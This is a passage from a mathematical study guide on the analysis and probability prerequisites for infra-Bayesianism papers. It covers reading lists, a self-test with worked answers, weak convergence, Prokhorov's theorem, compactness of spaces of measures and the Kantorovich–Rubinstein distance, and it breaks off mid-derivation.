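Kreyszig's first chapter covers metric spaces, convergence and completeness. The second covers normed spaces, which are vector spaces with a notion of length, and includes a section on compactness. The third is about inner products, and a reader of these papers can skim it. The fourth contains the Hahn–Banach theorem, which Kosoy's forecasting paper and the inframeasure posts cite. Kreyszig states it in terms of extending a linear function from a subspace to the whole space. The papers mostly use a consequence of it, that a hyperplane separates a closed convex set from any point outside the set. A reader will also need to learn how this follows from the extension theorem.

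Durrett's chapter numbers depend on the edition, and Kosoy doesn't give one. In the fourth edition, chapters 4 to 6 cover random walks, martingales and Markov chains. In the fifth (Durrett, 2019), the same chapters cover martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems, which concern long-run averages. Kosoy probably meant the fifth edition, since it came out four years before the list. Martingales and Markov chains are the safe choice because they are in the recommended range in both editions.

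A martingale is a sequence of random amounts whose expected next value is always the current one, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Durrett's chapter on martingales starts with conditional expectation. In the fourth edition, it also has a short section on regular conditional probabilities, which are the conditional measures given by the disintegration theorem. Durrett stars that section as optional, but anyone who plans to read Kosoy's forecasting paper should read it.

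The recommended chapters leave out integration and measurable sets, which Durrett covers in chapter 1 and assumes in later chapters. They also leave out weak convergence, which Durrett covers in chapter 3, mostly for measures on the real line. The free *Probability Theory Lecture Notes* (University of California, Davis, 2011) follthe first three chapters of Durrett and include a section on when sets of measures on the line are compact. Neither Kreyszig nor Durrett proves that ΔX is compact for a general compact metric space X, and neither covers measurable selection or fixed points of correspondences.

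Kosoy's list omits the five books, which is some evidence that a newcomer can start without topological measure theory. Kosoy also puts the forecasting paper, with all its selection theorems, under bonus materials. But this evidence is weak, because Kosoy calls the list flawed and hasn't read every entry from cover to cover. Kosoy also uses the list with scholars in MATS, a mentorship programme for alignment research, who, unlike someone working alone, can ask their mentor when a proof relies on a theorem it doesn't name. The audited papers often use the compactness of ΔX without saying so, so a solo reader should add that theorem to Kosoy's list and leave the rest of the subject until a particular paper needs it.

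### Where readers got stuck

Diffractor and Vanessa warned in 2020 that their infra-Bayesianism sequence builds new concepts on earlier ones and that nobody could read it in a single sitting, so they organised a group read-through. Less than five months later, adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) offered a guide to the posts because they were so dense. Shimi described switching between twenty Wikipedia pages on measure theory and functional analysis and still having trouble with the more abstract parts.

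Shimi avoided the difficulty by cutting histories off at a fixed length. With the lever machine, a fixed deterministic policy and two steps, there are only four possible outcomes. A measure is then a list of four nonnegative numbers, and the general object of the theory needs one more number for the offset. Everything becomes linear algebra, and a reader can draw the smallest cases. For discounted reward, the cutoff loses little because late steps hardly affect the value of a policy. But the reader misses the infinite case, including the proof that an exactly optimal policy exists.

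A reader of a later summary knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, and got lost in topology soon after the definition of an open set. They asked whether there was any alternative to learning both fields in full generality. They also guessed that the theory involves keeping a convex set of distributions, discarding those that observations rule out, and choosing by the worst case among the rest.

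That guess is right about credal sets but wrong about updating, as an example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows with only arithmetic. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, and after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" has a worst-case expected reward of 0.5, while naming the side that came up has a worst case of 0.25. But once the coin has landed heads, both answers have a worst case of 0, so an agent that follows the reader's rule has no reason to stick to the better plan. The agent also has to remember the reward each environment would have given after tails, an idea the reader would not have learned from studying topology.

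These reports come from people who got stuck and wrote about it, so we can't tell from them how common the difficulty is. But the gaps they describe differ, which is a good reason for readers to identify their own before buying a textbook.

### A self-test

A prepared reader should need about ten minutes for each problem.

1. Let $K_1\supseteq K_2\supseteq K_3\supseteq\dots$ be nonempty closed subsets of a compact metric space. Show that some point belongs to all of them. Then find nonempty closed subsets of the real line for which this fails.
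2. For the lever machine, let $\pi_n$ be the policy that pulls L after every history shorter than n and R after every other history. Does the sequence converge in the product topology, and if so, to what? Is every open set of policies a product of sets of actions, one set for each history?
3. Let E be the set of infinite histories in which the fraction of lit steps tends to 1/2. Show that E belongs to the σ-algebra generated by the prefix sets, which on this space is just the collection of Borel sets.
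4. A prior gives hypothesis i = 1, 2, 3, … the weight $2^{-i}$. An agent with discount factor γ has regret $r_i(\gamma)$ under hypothesis i. Each $r_i(\gamma)$ lies between 0 and 1 and tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. Show that the average regret $\sum_i 2^{-i}r_i(\gamma)$ tends to 0. Does this still hold if regrets can be arbitrarily large?
5. For continuous functions f on [0, 1], let $\|f\|=\max|f|$ and $T(f)=f(0)-\int_0^1 f(x)\,dx$. Find the norm of T as an element of the dual space, which is the largest value (or supremum) of |T(f)| over all f with $\|f\|\le 1$. Does any f attain it?
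6. A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if |f(x) − f(y)| is never more than K times the distance from x to y. Show that $\sqrt x$ is not Lipschitz on [0, 1] for any K. Then find, for every ε > 0, a Lipschitz function that stays within ε of it.

### Answers, and what to read after a wrong one

**Problem 1.** A decreasing sequence of nonempty compact sets $K_n$ in a metric space has a common point. Pick a point $x_n$ from each $K_n$. Some subsequence converges to a point $x$. For any $m$, all but finitely many terms of the subsequence lie in $K_m$, which is closed, so $x$ lies in $K_m$ too. Compactness is necessary here, since the half-lines $[n, \infty)$ are closed and nested but have no common point. The same argument shows that if evidence keeps shrinking a compact credal set, and the remaining set is closed and nonempty at every stage, then some measure belongs to all the remaining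 sets. The relevant reading is chapter 8 of Carothers's *Real Analysis*.

**Problem 2.** The policies converge to the one that always pulls L. With finitely many actions, convergence in the product topology means that for each finite history, the policies eventually agree with the limit on that history. Every $\pi_n$ with n > k pulls L after a history of length k. The answer to the second question is no. The policies that pull L after at least one of two given histories form an open set, but any product that contains them all also contains policies that pull R after both. This is an easy mistake to make, and Kosoy corrected a commenter on Gelb's sequence who made it. Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) recommends James Munkres's *Topology*, which covers the product topology in chapter 2.

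**Problem 3.** Let $A_{n,k}$ be the set of histories in which the fraction of lit steps among the first n is within 1/k of 1/2. Whether a history belongs to it depends on n steps, so it is a finite union of prefix sets. Then

$$E=\bigcap_{k\ge1}\ \bigcup_{m\ge1}\ \bigcap_{n\ge m}A_{n,k}.$$

Most of the skill here is translating "for every", "there is" and "from then on" into intersections and unions. Chapter 2 of Sheldon Axler's *Measure, Integration & Real Analysis* teaches this.

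**Problem 4.** Each term is at most $2^{-i}$, which has a finite sum over $i$, so we can move the limit inside the sum by dominated convergence. Without a bound on regret, the claim is false. Let $r_i(\gamma)=2^i$ when $i$ is the whole-number part of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and 0 otherwise. Each $r_i(\gamma)$ tends to 0, yet the average is always 1. Gelb validly takes this step in the proof section on reinforcement learning, using the prior weights as the bounds. Gelb also uses dominated convergence to cut off discounted loss after step $N$, but a simpler argument would do, since the remainder is at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ on every history. Axler covers the theorem in chapter 3.

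**Problem 5.** The norm is 2. It can't be larger, because both f(0) and the integral lie between −1 and 1. If f falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 1/n and stays there, then T(f) = 2 − 1/n. No function attains 2, since it would have to jump from 1 to −1 immediately after 0 (or the reverse). Like every element of the dual on a compact metric space, T integrates f against a signed measure, here the point mass at 0 minus the uniform measure. Section 1.4 of Runde's (2003) lecture notes, *Linear Analysis*, introduces dual spaces.

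**Problem 6.** The slope of $\sqrt x$ between 0 and x is $1/\sqrt x$, which grows without bound as x approaches 0. The function $\sqrt{x+\varepsilon^2}$ stays within ε of $\sqrt x$, and its slope is at most 1/(2ε). The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between two measures is the largest difference between their expectations of any function with Lipschitz constant 1, so it directly bounds the difference only for Lipschitz functions. Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025) needs this kind of approximation for that reason. If two measures are at distance d > 0, their expectations of $\sqrt x$ differ by at most 2ε + d/(2ε), which is $2\sqrt d$ when $\varepsilon=\sqrt d/2$.

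For a general compact metric space, the chapter to read is chapter 12 of Carothers, on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. There is also a direct formula. For a continuous f, let

$$f_K(x)=\min_y\,\bigl(f(y)+K\,d(x,y)\bigr).$$

The function $f_K$ has Lipschitz constant K and never exceeds f. Because f has a bounded range, the minimising y must be close to x when K is large, so $f_K$ approaches f uniformly.

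Axler's book, Runde's notes and a draft of Terence Tao's *An Introduction to Measure Theory* are free to download. Section 1.4 of Tao's book is another source for problems 3 and 4. Carothers and Munkres are not free, but Sidney Morris's *Topology Without Tears* is, and it covers the first two problems. Durrett has posted a draft of the fifth edition of *Probability*. Gerald Folland's *Real Analysis*, which Gelb also recommends, has nearly everything in the test in one volume. It is terse, though, and works better as a second book.

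The first two problems matter most because almost every existence proof in the compact setting relies on the material they test. A reader who fails only problem 5 or 6 can start on Gelb's sequence straight away.

### Prerequisites first, or a paper first

The recommended chapters of Kreyszig and Durrett come to about 450 pages, and Durrett's chapter on measure theory adds another 40. These chapters also have prerequisites. Kelderman (2020), reviewing Durrett's fifth edition for the Mathematical Association of America, warned that it is a rigorous text for readers with prior knowledge. Working through all of this first suits people who fail most of the test, have a course or study group to keep them going, or already know they want to prove new theorems. The risk is spending months on inner products and random walks before finding out whether the agenda is interesting.

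The alternative is to start with a paper and look things up as they arise. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* suits this approach because Gelb keeps the longer proofs in separate posts. The first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, consists of arguments about coin flips and bets and needs almost no topology. In the proof section for the second part, Gelb points out which proof a reader who knows only basic analysis and probability can follow. Starting with a paper suits anyone who passes four or more of the problems or plans to work in the finite setting. It is also the better choice for most newcomers, provided they first resolve any trouble with problems 1 and 2.

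A reader who learns only what a proof mentions is poorly prepared to notice when the proof is wrong. Some slips are harmless once seen, but a beginner could spend an evening on one. For example, in the proof that the history space is compact, Gelb's proof section on credal sets several times has the distance d(h, h′) where it should have t(h, h′), the first step at which the histories differ.

Gelb's proof section on reinforcement learning contains a more serious mistake. To show that some optimal policy is deterministic, it treats every randomised policy as a countable mixture of deterministic ones. But there are uncountably many deterministic policies, and some randomised policies are not countable mixtures of them. Suppose the lamp always stays dark and the agent tosses a fair coin at each step to choose a lever. Every infinite history then has probability 0, whereas a countable mixture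 of deterministic policies would give at least one history a positive probability. The result is still true, and the proof can be repaired by replacing the sum with an integral over the space of policies. The integral requires a measure on the product space from problem 2, with measurable sets built up as in problem 3.

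## Convergence and compactness of probability measures

The first theorem to learn is that ΔX is compact whenever X is a compact metric space. The textbooks contain two quite different proofs. One constructs the limit measure directly, and the other obtains it from general theorems about linear functionals. Both assume a good intuition for weak convergence, and readers can easily overestimate how much of it they have.

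### An event that disappears in the limit

Suppose the agent always pulls L, so only the lamp's readings matter. Let $\mu_n$ be the measure under which a fair coin sets the lamp at each of the first n steps and the lamp then stays dark. Let μ be the measure under which a fair coin sets the lamp at every step.

The measures $\mu_n$ converge weakly to $\mu$. If $w$ is a string of $k$ readings, then $\mu_n[w]=2^{-k}=\mu[w]$ for all $n \ge k$. So every prefix probability converges, which implies weak convergence on this space. The expected discounted reward also converges, since it is $\tfrac12-2^{-(n+1)}$ under $\mu_n$ and $\tfrac12$ under $\mu$.

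Let E be the event that the lamp eventually stays dark. E has probability 1 under every $\mu_n$. Under μ, for each m, the lamp has probability 0 of staying dark from step m on. E is the union of these countably many events, so μ(E) = 0.

Weak convergence of measures does not guarantee that the probability of every event converges. It does guarantee this for any event that depends on finitely many steps, and because people usually check only those events, they often assume it holds for all events. It can fail for an event like E, because no finite run of readings determines whether E happens.

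*Convergence of Probability Measures* (Billingsley, 1999) gives much the same example on the interval [0, 1]. If a computer generates n random decimal digits and puts a decimal point in front, the result is approximately uniform for large n. But the result is always rational, and the uniform distribution gives the rationals probability 0. If we read the lamp's history as binary digits, $\mu_n$ becomes the binary version of this example.

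The hypothesis "the lamp eventually stays dark" corresponds to the set of all measures that give E probability 1. This set is convex but not weakly closed. Every measure ν is a weak limit of measures in the set, since one can follow ν for n steps, leave the lamp dark afterwards, and let n grow. The smallest credal set containing the hypothesis is therefore the set of all measures on lamp readings. As a result, knowing that the lamp eventually stays dark does not improve the worst-case expected reward of an agent whose reward is continuous.

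### The portmanteau theorem

The portmanteau theorem identifies the probabilities that do converge. The boundary ∂A of a set A consists of the points that are limits both of points in A and of points outside it. For Borel probability measures on any metric space, these five conditions are equivalent:

1. $\mu_n$ converges weakly to μ.
2. $\int f\,d\mu_n\to\int f\,d\mu$ for every bounded, uniformly continuous f.
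3. $\limsup_n\mu_n(F)\le\mu(F)$ for every closed set F.
4. $\liminf_n\mu_n(G)\ge\mu(G)$ for every open set G.
5. $\mu_n(A)\to\mu(A)$ for every Borel set A with μ(∂A) = 0.

A closed set can gain probability in the limit, but it can't lose any. For example, the point masses at 1/n give the closed set {0} probability 0, while their limit gives it probability 1. In the coin example, the boundary of E is the whole space, because every finite string of readings has some continuations that end in permanent darkness and others that don't. So condition 5 gives no information about E.

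Even an open event can lose probability in the limit. Let G be the event that for some k ≥ 0 the lamp is dark at every step from k to 2k + 1. Whenever G occurs, finitely many steps establish it, so G is open. It also contains E, so $\mu_n(G)=1$ for all n. Under μ, the lamp is dark at every step from k to 2k + 1 with probability $2^{-(k+2)}$ for each k. These probabilities sum to 1/2, so μ(G) is at most 1/2.

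Billingsley proves the theorem in about a page. To get from condition 2 to condition 3, take a closed set F and the function

$$f_\varepsilon(x)=\max\bigl(0,\;1-d(x,F)/\varepsilon\bigr),$$

which is 1 on F and 0 at distance ε or more from it. Then $\limsup_n\mu_n(F)\le\int f_\varepsilon\,d\mu$, and the right-hand side shrinks to μ(F) as ε tends to 0. Taking complements turns condition 3 into condition 4. If μ(∂A) = 0, the interior and the closure of A have the same probability under μ, and the two inequalities squeeze $\mu_n(A)$ towards it.

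To return from condition 5 to condition 1, it is enough to consider functions with values strictly between 0 and 1, for which

$$\int f\,d\mu=\int_0^1\mu(\{f>t\})\,dt.$$

If f is continuous, the boundary of {f > t} lies inside {f = t}. The sets {f = t} are disjoint for different t, so only countably many have positive probability. For every other t, the probability of {f > t} converges, so the integrals converge too.

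The theorem gives a quick test of whether a condition defines a closed set of measures. Weak limits preserve upper bounds on the probability of an open event and lower bounds on the probability of a closed event. For example, "the lamp never lights, with probability at least 0.9" defines a weakly closed set, because never lighting is a closed event. The condition "the lamp lights at some point, with probability at least 0.9" doesn't define a weakly closed set, because a lamp that first lights at step n satisfies it however large n is, but as n grows, the lamp's distribution converges weakly to that of a lamp that never lights.

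By Billingsley's mapping theorem, the expectation of a bounded discontinuous reward also converges if its discontinuities have probability 0 under the limit measure. Suppose the agent gets 1 if its discounted reward exceeds 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The expectation is $\tfrac12-2^{-n}$ under $\mu_n$, which converges to 1/2, the expectation under μ. The theorem applies because a discounted reward of exactly 1/2 has probability 0 under μ. A credal set may still lack a worst measure, because it may contain other measures that put positive probability on the discontinuities.

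### Escaping mass, tightness and Prokhorov's theorem

On the real line, a sequence of probability measures may have no weakly convergent subsequence. Let $\delta_n$ be the point mass at the whole number n, and suppose some subsequence converges weakly to a probability measure μ. For any whole number k, the open interval (−k, k) has probability 0 under $\delta_n$ once n ≥ k, so condition 4 gives μ(−k, k) = 0. These intervals cover the line, so μ(ℝ) = 0, which contradicts μ being a probability measure.

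Mass can also escape by spreading out. Billingsley considers measures that put probability 1/2 on the point 0 and spread the other half evenly over [−n, n]. For n ≥ k, the interval (−k, k) has probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{k}{2n}$, which tends to 1/2 as n grows. Any limit would give each bounded interval a probability of at most 1/2, so again no probability measure can be the limit.

A set Γ of probability measures is *tight* if for every ε > 0 there is one compact set K with μ(K) > 1 − ε for every μ in Γ. The point masses $\delta_n$ at the positive integers are not tight, because each compact set on the line is bounded and so contains only finitely many integers. A set of normal distributions on the line is tight exactly when their means and variances are bounded.

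Prokhorov's theorem has two halves:

- On any metric space, every sequence in a tight set of probability measures has a weakly convergent subsequence. The limit is a probability measure, though it may lie outside the set.
- On a Polish space, any set of probability measures with this subsequence property is tight.

Applications mostly use the first half. The second half explains why Appel and Kosoy add a condition of this kind in the inframeasure posts when they move from compact spaces to Polish ones. For sets of probability measures, a weaker condition would not have given compactness. The second half also implies that a single probability measure on a Polish space is always tight, since a one-element set has the subsequence property.

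*Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) applies this last fact to games with a continuum of players, whose characteristics lie in a Polish space that need not be compact. The paper fixes the distribution ν of characteristics and takes actions from a compact space Y. The set of all joint distributions of characteristics and actions with marginal ν is then compact. For any ε > 0, there is a compact K with ν(K) > 1 − ε. The product K × Y is compact, and every joint distribution in the set gives it probability above 1 − ε, so the set is tight. It is also closed, since weak limits keep the marginal ν.

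The same reasoning works for a machine with a counter and a lamp. If an agent knows the distribution of the counter's reading but nothing about how the lamp depends on it, the agent's credal set is compact even though the space of outcomes is not.

### Compactness by way of tightness

If X is a compact metric space, every set of probability measures on X is tight, because K = X works for every ε. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence in ΔX has a convergent subsequence. The weak topology on ΔX also comes from a metric, so ΔX is compact.

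This deduction takes one line only because the difficulty is in the proof of the theorem. *Compactify No More?*, a short note on Prokhorov's theorem, notes that the compactness of ΔX is far less obvious than the tightness, and begins with measures supported on 100 points. Such a measure is described by a list of 100 positions in X and 100 weights in [0, 1]. Any sequence of these measures has a subsequence along which all 200 entries converge, and the limits describe the limit measure. A general measure has no finite description, so the proof needs a countable one.

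On the history space, we can use prefix probabilities to find a convergent subsequence of a sequence of probability measures. We list the prefix sets and choose a subsequence along which the probability of the first set converges, then a further subsequence along which the probability of the second also converges, and so on. The probability of every prefix set converges along the diagonal sequence, whose k-th term is the k-th term of the k-th subsequence. In the limit, the probability of a prefix is still the sum of the probabilities of its one-step continuations, so the limits are consistent, and an extension theorem gives a measure with these prefix probabilities.

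In a space such as [0, 1] there are no useful sets that are both open and closed, and the limits of probabilities can be wrong at the edges of sets. Billingsley's proof deals with this in five steps, which simplify as follows when X is compact:

1. Choose a countable collection of open sets such that, whenever a point x lies in an open set G, some A in the collection contains x and has its closure inside G. Let $\mathcal H$ consist of the empty set and all finite unions of closures of these sets.
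2. By the diagonal argument just described, choose a subsequence along which $\mu_n(H)$ converges for every H in $\mathcal H$. Write α(H) for the limit.
3. Correct α at the edges. For an open set G, let β(G) be the supremum of α(H) over all H in $\mathcal H$ that lie inside G. For an arbitrary set M, let γ(M) be the infimum of β(G) over all open G that contain M.
4. Show that γ is an outer measure and that closed sets satisfy Carathéodory's condition for measurability. Carathéodory's theorem then gives a measure μ on the Borel sets with μ(G) = β(G) for open G. Since X itself belongs to $\mathcal H$, μ(X) = 1.
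5. If H lies inside G, then $\alpha(H)\le\liminf_n\mu_n(G)$ along the subsequence. Taking the supremum over H gives $\mu(G)\le\liminf_n\mu_n(G)$, which is condition 4 of the portmanteau theorem. The subsequence therefore converges weakly to μ.

Step 3 is needed because α can differ from the limit measure. For the point masses at 1/2 + 1/n, α gives the interval [0, 1/2] the value 0, while the limit measure gives it probability 1. Step 3 corrects this because every open set that contains [0, 1/2] also contains a closed interval around 1/2, to which α gives the value 1.

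The proof needs compactness in step 4. To show that β is countably subadditive, we cover a set H by countably many open sets and need finitely many of them to cover H. When X isn't compact, Billingsley intersects the closures in step 1 with compact sets $K_1\subseteq K_2\subseteq\dots$ chosen so that every $\mu_n$ gives $K_u$ probability above 1 − 1/u. Tightness guarantees that such sets exist. It also ensures that no mass is lost, because μ(X) is at least 1 − 1/u for every u.

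The proof needs metric spaces, the diagonal argument and outer measures, but no functional analysis. A reader who has never seen Carathéodory's theorem should learn it first, since Billingsley refers readers to an earlier textbook, *Probability and Measure*, for that theorem.

### Compactness by way of Riesz and Alaoglu

The other proof treats a measure as a rule that assigns a number to each continuous function. Let X be a compact metric space and let C(X) be the space of continuous real functions on X, with norm $\|f\|=\max|f|$. Each finite signed measure m gives a continuous linear map $f\mapsto\int f\,dm$ from C(X) to the real numbers. By the *Riesz representation theorem*, every continuous linear map from C(X) to the real numbers comes from exactly one finite signed measure in this way. The map's norm equals the measure's total variation norm, which is the mass of its positive part plus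 the mass of its negative part. For the difference of two probability measures, this is twice the total variation distance defined earlier.

*Alaoglu's theorem* concerns the dual of any normed space. In the weak* topology, maps $\varphi_n$ converge to φ when $\varphi_n(f)\to\varphi(f)$ for every f. The theorem is that the closed unit ball of the dual is compact in this topology. *The narrow topology on the set of Borel probability measures* combines the two theorems to show that ΔX is compact. With the proof of Alaoglu's theorem filled in, the argument runs as follows:

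1. View a linear map φ of norm at most 1 as a list of numbers φ(f), one for each f in C(X). Each number lies in the interval $[-\|f\|,\|f\|]$.
2. The product of all these intervals is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Each instance of linearity, such as φ(f + g) = φ(f) + φ(g), involves only finitely many entries of the list, so it survives limits. The unit ball is therefore a closed subset of a compact space, which proves Alaoglu's theorem.
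3. Consider the maps in the ball with φ(1) = 1 and φ(f) ≥ 0 whenever f ≥ 0. Each of these conditions involves a single entry, so these maps form a closed subset of the ball, which is again compact.
4. By the Riesz theorem, each such map is integration against a measure. The measure is nonnegative and has total mass 1, so it is a probability measure. Conversely, every probability measure gives such a map. On these measures the weak* topology is the weak topology, so ΔX is compact.

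The hard part is now the proof of the Riesz theorem. One standard proof builds an outer measure from φ, starting with open sets, much as Billingsley builds one from α. Assuming the Riesz theorem makes the proof of compactness very short, but a reader who also wants to prove that theorem saves little work.

C(X) also has a countable dense subset when X is compact metric, so countably many functions are enough to test weak convergence, and the weak topology comes from a metric. *Probabilities on a Lusin space* constructs this subset from a dense sequence of points $x_1,x_2,\dots$ and the functions $d(x,x_k)$. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, polynomials in these functions approximate every continuous function, and polynomials with rational coefficients are enough.

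On the real line, the Riesz step fails. Alaoglu's theorem still applies to the dual of the bounded continuous functions, so the point masses $\delta_n$ have limit points in the dual's unit ball. These limit points don't come from measures, and neither do the maps on the counter that Appel and Kosoy's duality proof has to exclude.

Any separable metric space X can be embedded in the Hilbert cube $[0,1]^{\mathbb N}$, which is compact. A tight sequence of probability measures on X can therefore be treated as a sequence of measures on the cube, where some subsequence converges. Because the sequence is tight, for each m there is a compact set $K_m$ in X that has probability above 1 − 1/m under every measure in the sequence. This set is also closed in the cube, so by condition 3 of the portmanteau theorem it has probability at least 1 − 1/m under the limit. X therefore has probability 1 under the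 limit. This proves the first half of Prokhorov's theorem for separable spaces without Billingsley's construction.

### Signed measures in the inframeasure posts

The 2020 posts on infradistributions work in a larger space than ΔX. Their basic object is a pair (m, b), where m is a finite signed measure on a compact metric space and b is a number no smaller than the mass of m's negative part. Signed measures let Appel and Kosoy enlarge a set of such pairs as far as possible without changing any worst-case expectation.

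Billingsley's proof doesn't carry over directly to signed measures. The signed measures $\delta_0-\delta_{1/n}$ converge weakly to the zero measure, but each assigns the value 1 to the closed set {0}, so condition 3 of the portmanteau theorem fails. The construction of α also fails, because it requires a set to have at least the measure of each of its subsets.

The other proof covers signed measures directly, since they make up the dual of C(X). Any weak*-closed set of signed measures with bounded total variation norm is compact, because it is a closed subset of a multiple of the unit ball. A central lemma in the posts is that the pairs (m, b) in which the positive part of m has mass at most λ and b is at most β form a compact set. The negative part of m has mass at most b, so the norm of m is at most λ + β and Alaoglu's theorem applies.

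Appel and Kosoy instead prove the lemma by splitting m into its positive and negative parts, rescaling each part to a probability measure, and picking a subsequence along which both probability measures, both masses and b converge. This uses only the compactness of ΔX, so a reader who knows Billingsley's proof can follow it. However, the limits of the two parts need not be the positive and negative parts of the limit. In the example above, both parts converge to $\delta_0$ and cancel. Cancellation can only reduce the masses, so the bounds still hold.

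The posts test whether sets of pairs (m, b) are closed by taking limits of sequences. This works because the weak topology comes from a metric on sets of bounded norm, and all pairs close enough to a given one have bounded norm, since the norm of m is at most m(X) + 2b, which is continuous in (m, b). The test can fail in the space of all signed measures if X is infinite. The weak topology there doesn't come from a metric, and a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences without being closed.

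### What to read in each book

| | Billingsley | Aliprantis and Border | Bogachev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portmanteau theorem | Theorem 2.1 | Theorem 15.3 | Section 8.2 |
| Prokhorov's theorem | Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 | Section 15.5 | Section 8.6 |
| ΔX is compact | Theorem 5.1 with K = X | Theorem 15.11 | Section 8.9 |
| Riesz representation | Not needed | Corollary 14.15 | Section 7.10 |
| Length of the relevant part | About 25 pages | About 125 pages | About 90 pages |

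Billingsley is the best place to start for most newcomers. Sections 1, 2 and 5, all in chapter 1, contain everything in the tightness proof except the outer measure theory. Billingsley wrote the second edition with students in mind, and many of its examples are there to prevent a particular wrong guess. The pages on "Integration to the Limit" in section 3 are also worth reading for anyone working with unbounded rewards, because weak convergence alone doesn't make the expectations of unbounded functions converge.

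Most of the rest of the book can wait. Section 4, which Billingsley marks as optional, applies the theory to long cycles in permutations and large prime divisors. Section 6 is also optional, apart from its treatment of a metric for weak convergence. Chapters 2 and 3 cover C, the space of continuous functions on [0, 1], and D, a space of functions with jumps. These are the natural spaces for continuous-time processes such as Brownian motion.

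C and D aren't needed to model agents that act in discrete steps. Weak convergence is also simpler on the history space, where measures converge if the probabilities of all finite prefixes converge. The analogous statement for C is false. Let $z_n$ be the function that rises from 0 to 1 on [0, 1/n], falls back to 0 on [1/n, 2/n] and stays there. At any finite list of times, $z_n$ is 0 once n is large enough. But its maximum is always 1, so the point masses at $z_n$ do not converge weakly to the point mass at the zero function. Much of chapters 2 and 3 deals with this problem, so a researcher who wanted to model agents in continuous time would have to come back to them.

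Chapters 4 and 5 cover dependent variables and other modes of convergence. Chapter 4's martingale section is about limit theorems for sums, so it can't replace Durrett's chapter, which has the convergence theorems needed for Kosoy's forecasting paper.

Aliprantis and Border (2006) wrote *Infinite Dimensional Analysis* for readers who need functional analysis but don't plan to specialise in it. The material leading to compactness is in chapters 5 (topological vector spaces), 6 (normed spaces), 14 (Riesz representation theorems) and 15 (probability measures), which total 125 pages. Half of those pages are in chapter 5, and a reader who has finished Kreyszig's first four chapters can begin with chapter 6 and look back when necessary. Theorem 15.11 also includes the converse, that ΔX is compact and metrizable only if X is compact.

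This route is worth the extra reading for anyone who plans to study the inframeasure posts closely, because the same chapters explain the duality between signed measures and continuous functions. Tausk's free lecture notes cover much of the same material more briefly, and their appendix on the Riesz theorem treats the compact case separately.

Chapter 8 of Bogachev's *Measure Theory* (2007), in the second volume, covers weak convergence. It works with signed measures and general topological spaces, and section 8.2 treats nonnegative measures separately. Section 8.6 gives Prokhorov's theorem for signed measures on Polish spaces, which requires a bound on total variation as well as tightness. This generality makes the chapter slow for a first reading, since a newcomer has to work out which hypotheses hold automatically on a compact metric space. The chapter is more useful for looking up a particular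 question, such as which spaces other than Polish ones satisfy the second half of Prokhorov's theorem. The supplements to the chapter discuss these spaces, and readers can go straight to that discussion because almost all the supplementary sections are independent of one another.

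## Distances between beliefs

The weak topology determines whether a sequence of measures converges, but not how far apart two measures are. Proofs about learning need a distance to bound how much reward an agent loses when its belief is slightly wrong. Kosoy's forecasting paper, the inframeasure posts and Gelb's proof sections all use the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance.

### Two definitions

For probability measures μ and ν on a metric space, let

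$$d_{KR}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_f\Bigl(\int f\,d\mu-\int f\,d\nu\Bigr),$$

where f ranges over the functions with Lipschitz constant 1. If f is a reward, the bracket is the change in expected reward when μ replaces ν. The lever machine's discounted reward is one of these functions, since two histories that first differ at step t are $2^{-t}$ apart and their rewards differ by at most $2^{-t}$. Two beliefs at distance 0.01 therefore never disagree by more than 0.01 about its expected value.

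The second definition treats μ as a heap of sand that someone has to move until it has the shape of ν. A *transport plan*, or coupling, is a probability measure π on pairs (x, y) such that x has distribution μ and y has distribution ν. It specifies how much sand goes from where to where. The distance is the lowest average length of the journey:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\inf_\pi\int d(x,y)\,d\pi(x,y).$$

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that these two numbers are equal on any Polish space, provided both measures have a finite expected distance from some fixed point. Half of it takes one line. If f has Lipschitz constant 1 and π is any plan, then

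$$\int f\,d\mu-\int f\,d\nu=\int\bigl(f(x)-f(y)\bigr)\,d\pi(x,y)\le\int d(x,y)\,d\pi(x,y),$$

so every test function gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan. The hard half is that there is no gap between the best function and the best plan. If the space is finite, finding the best plan is a linear programme, and the equality is an instance of linear programming duality.

Much of the literature calls this distance the Wasserstein distance of order 1. *Optimal Transport* (Villani, 2009) uses both names. Wasserstein distances of higher order average a power of d(x, y) instead, and none of the audited papers depends on them.

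### An example with numbers

The measures $\mu_n$ from the previous section converge weakly to μ as n grows. A fair coin sets the lamp at every step under μ, but only for the first n steps under $\mu_n$, after which the lamp stays dark.

To get an upper bound, use the same n tosses for both sequences. They then agree until the first lit step of the second sequence at or after step n. That step is n + j with probability $2^{-(j+1)}$, so the plan costs

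$$\sum_{j\ge0}2^{-(j+1)}\,2^{-(n+j)}=\tfrac23\cdot2^{-n}.$$

For n = 10 this is about 0.00065.

A sum over prefixes confirms that no plan does better. If x and y first differ at step t, then for each length k > t exactly two prefix sets contain one of them but not the other, and for k ≤ t there are none. Since $\sum_{k>t}2\cdot2^{-(k+1)}=2^{-t}$, giving each such set of length k the weight $2^{-(k+1)}$ and adding up the weights recovers d(x, y). Under any plan, the probability that exactly one of x and y lies in [w] is at least |μ[w] − ν[w]|. Every plan between μ and ν therefore costs at least

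$$\sum_{k\ge1}2^{-(k+1)}\sum_{|w|=k}\bigl|\mu[w]-\nu[w]\bigr|.$$

For the two coin measures, prefixes of length up to n contribute nothing. At length n + j, each prefix of length n has one continuation by j dark steps, to which $\mu_n$ gives probability $2^{-n}$ and μ gives $2^{-(n+j)}$. To each of the other $2^j-1$ continuations, $\mu_n$ gives 0 and μ gives $2^{-(n+j)}$. The differences at this length add up to $2(1-2^{-j})$, so the whole sum is

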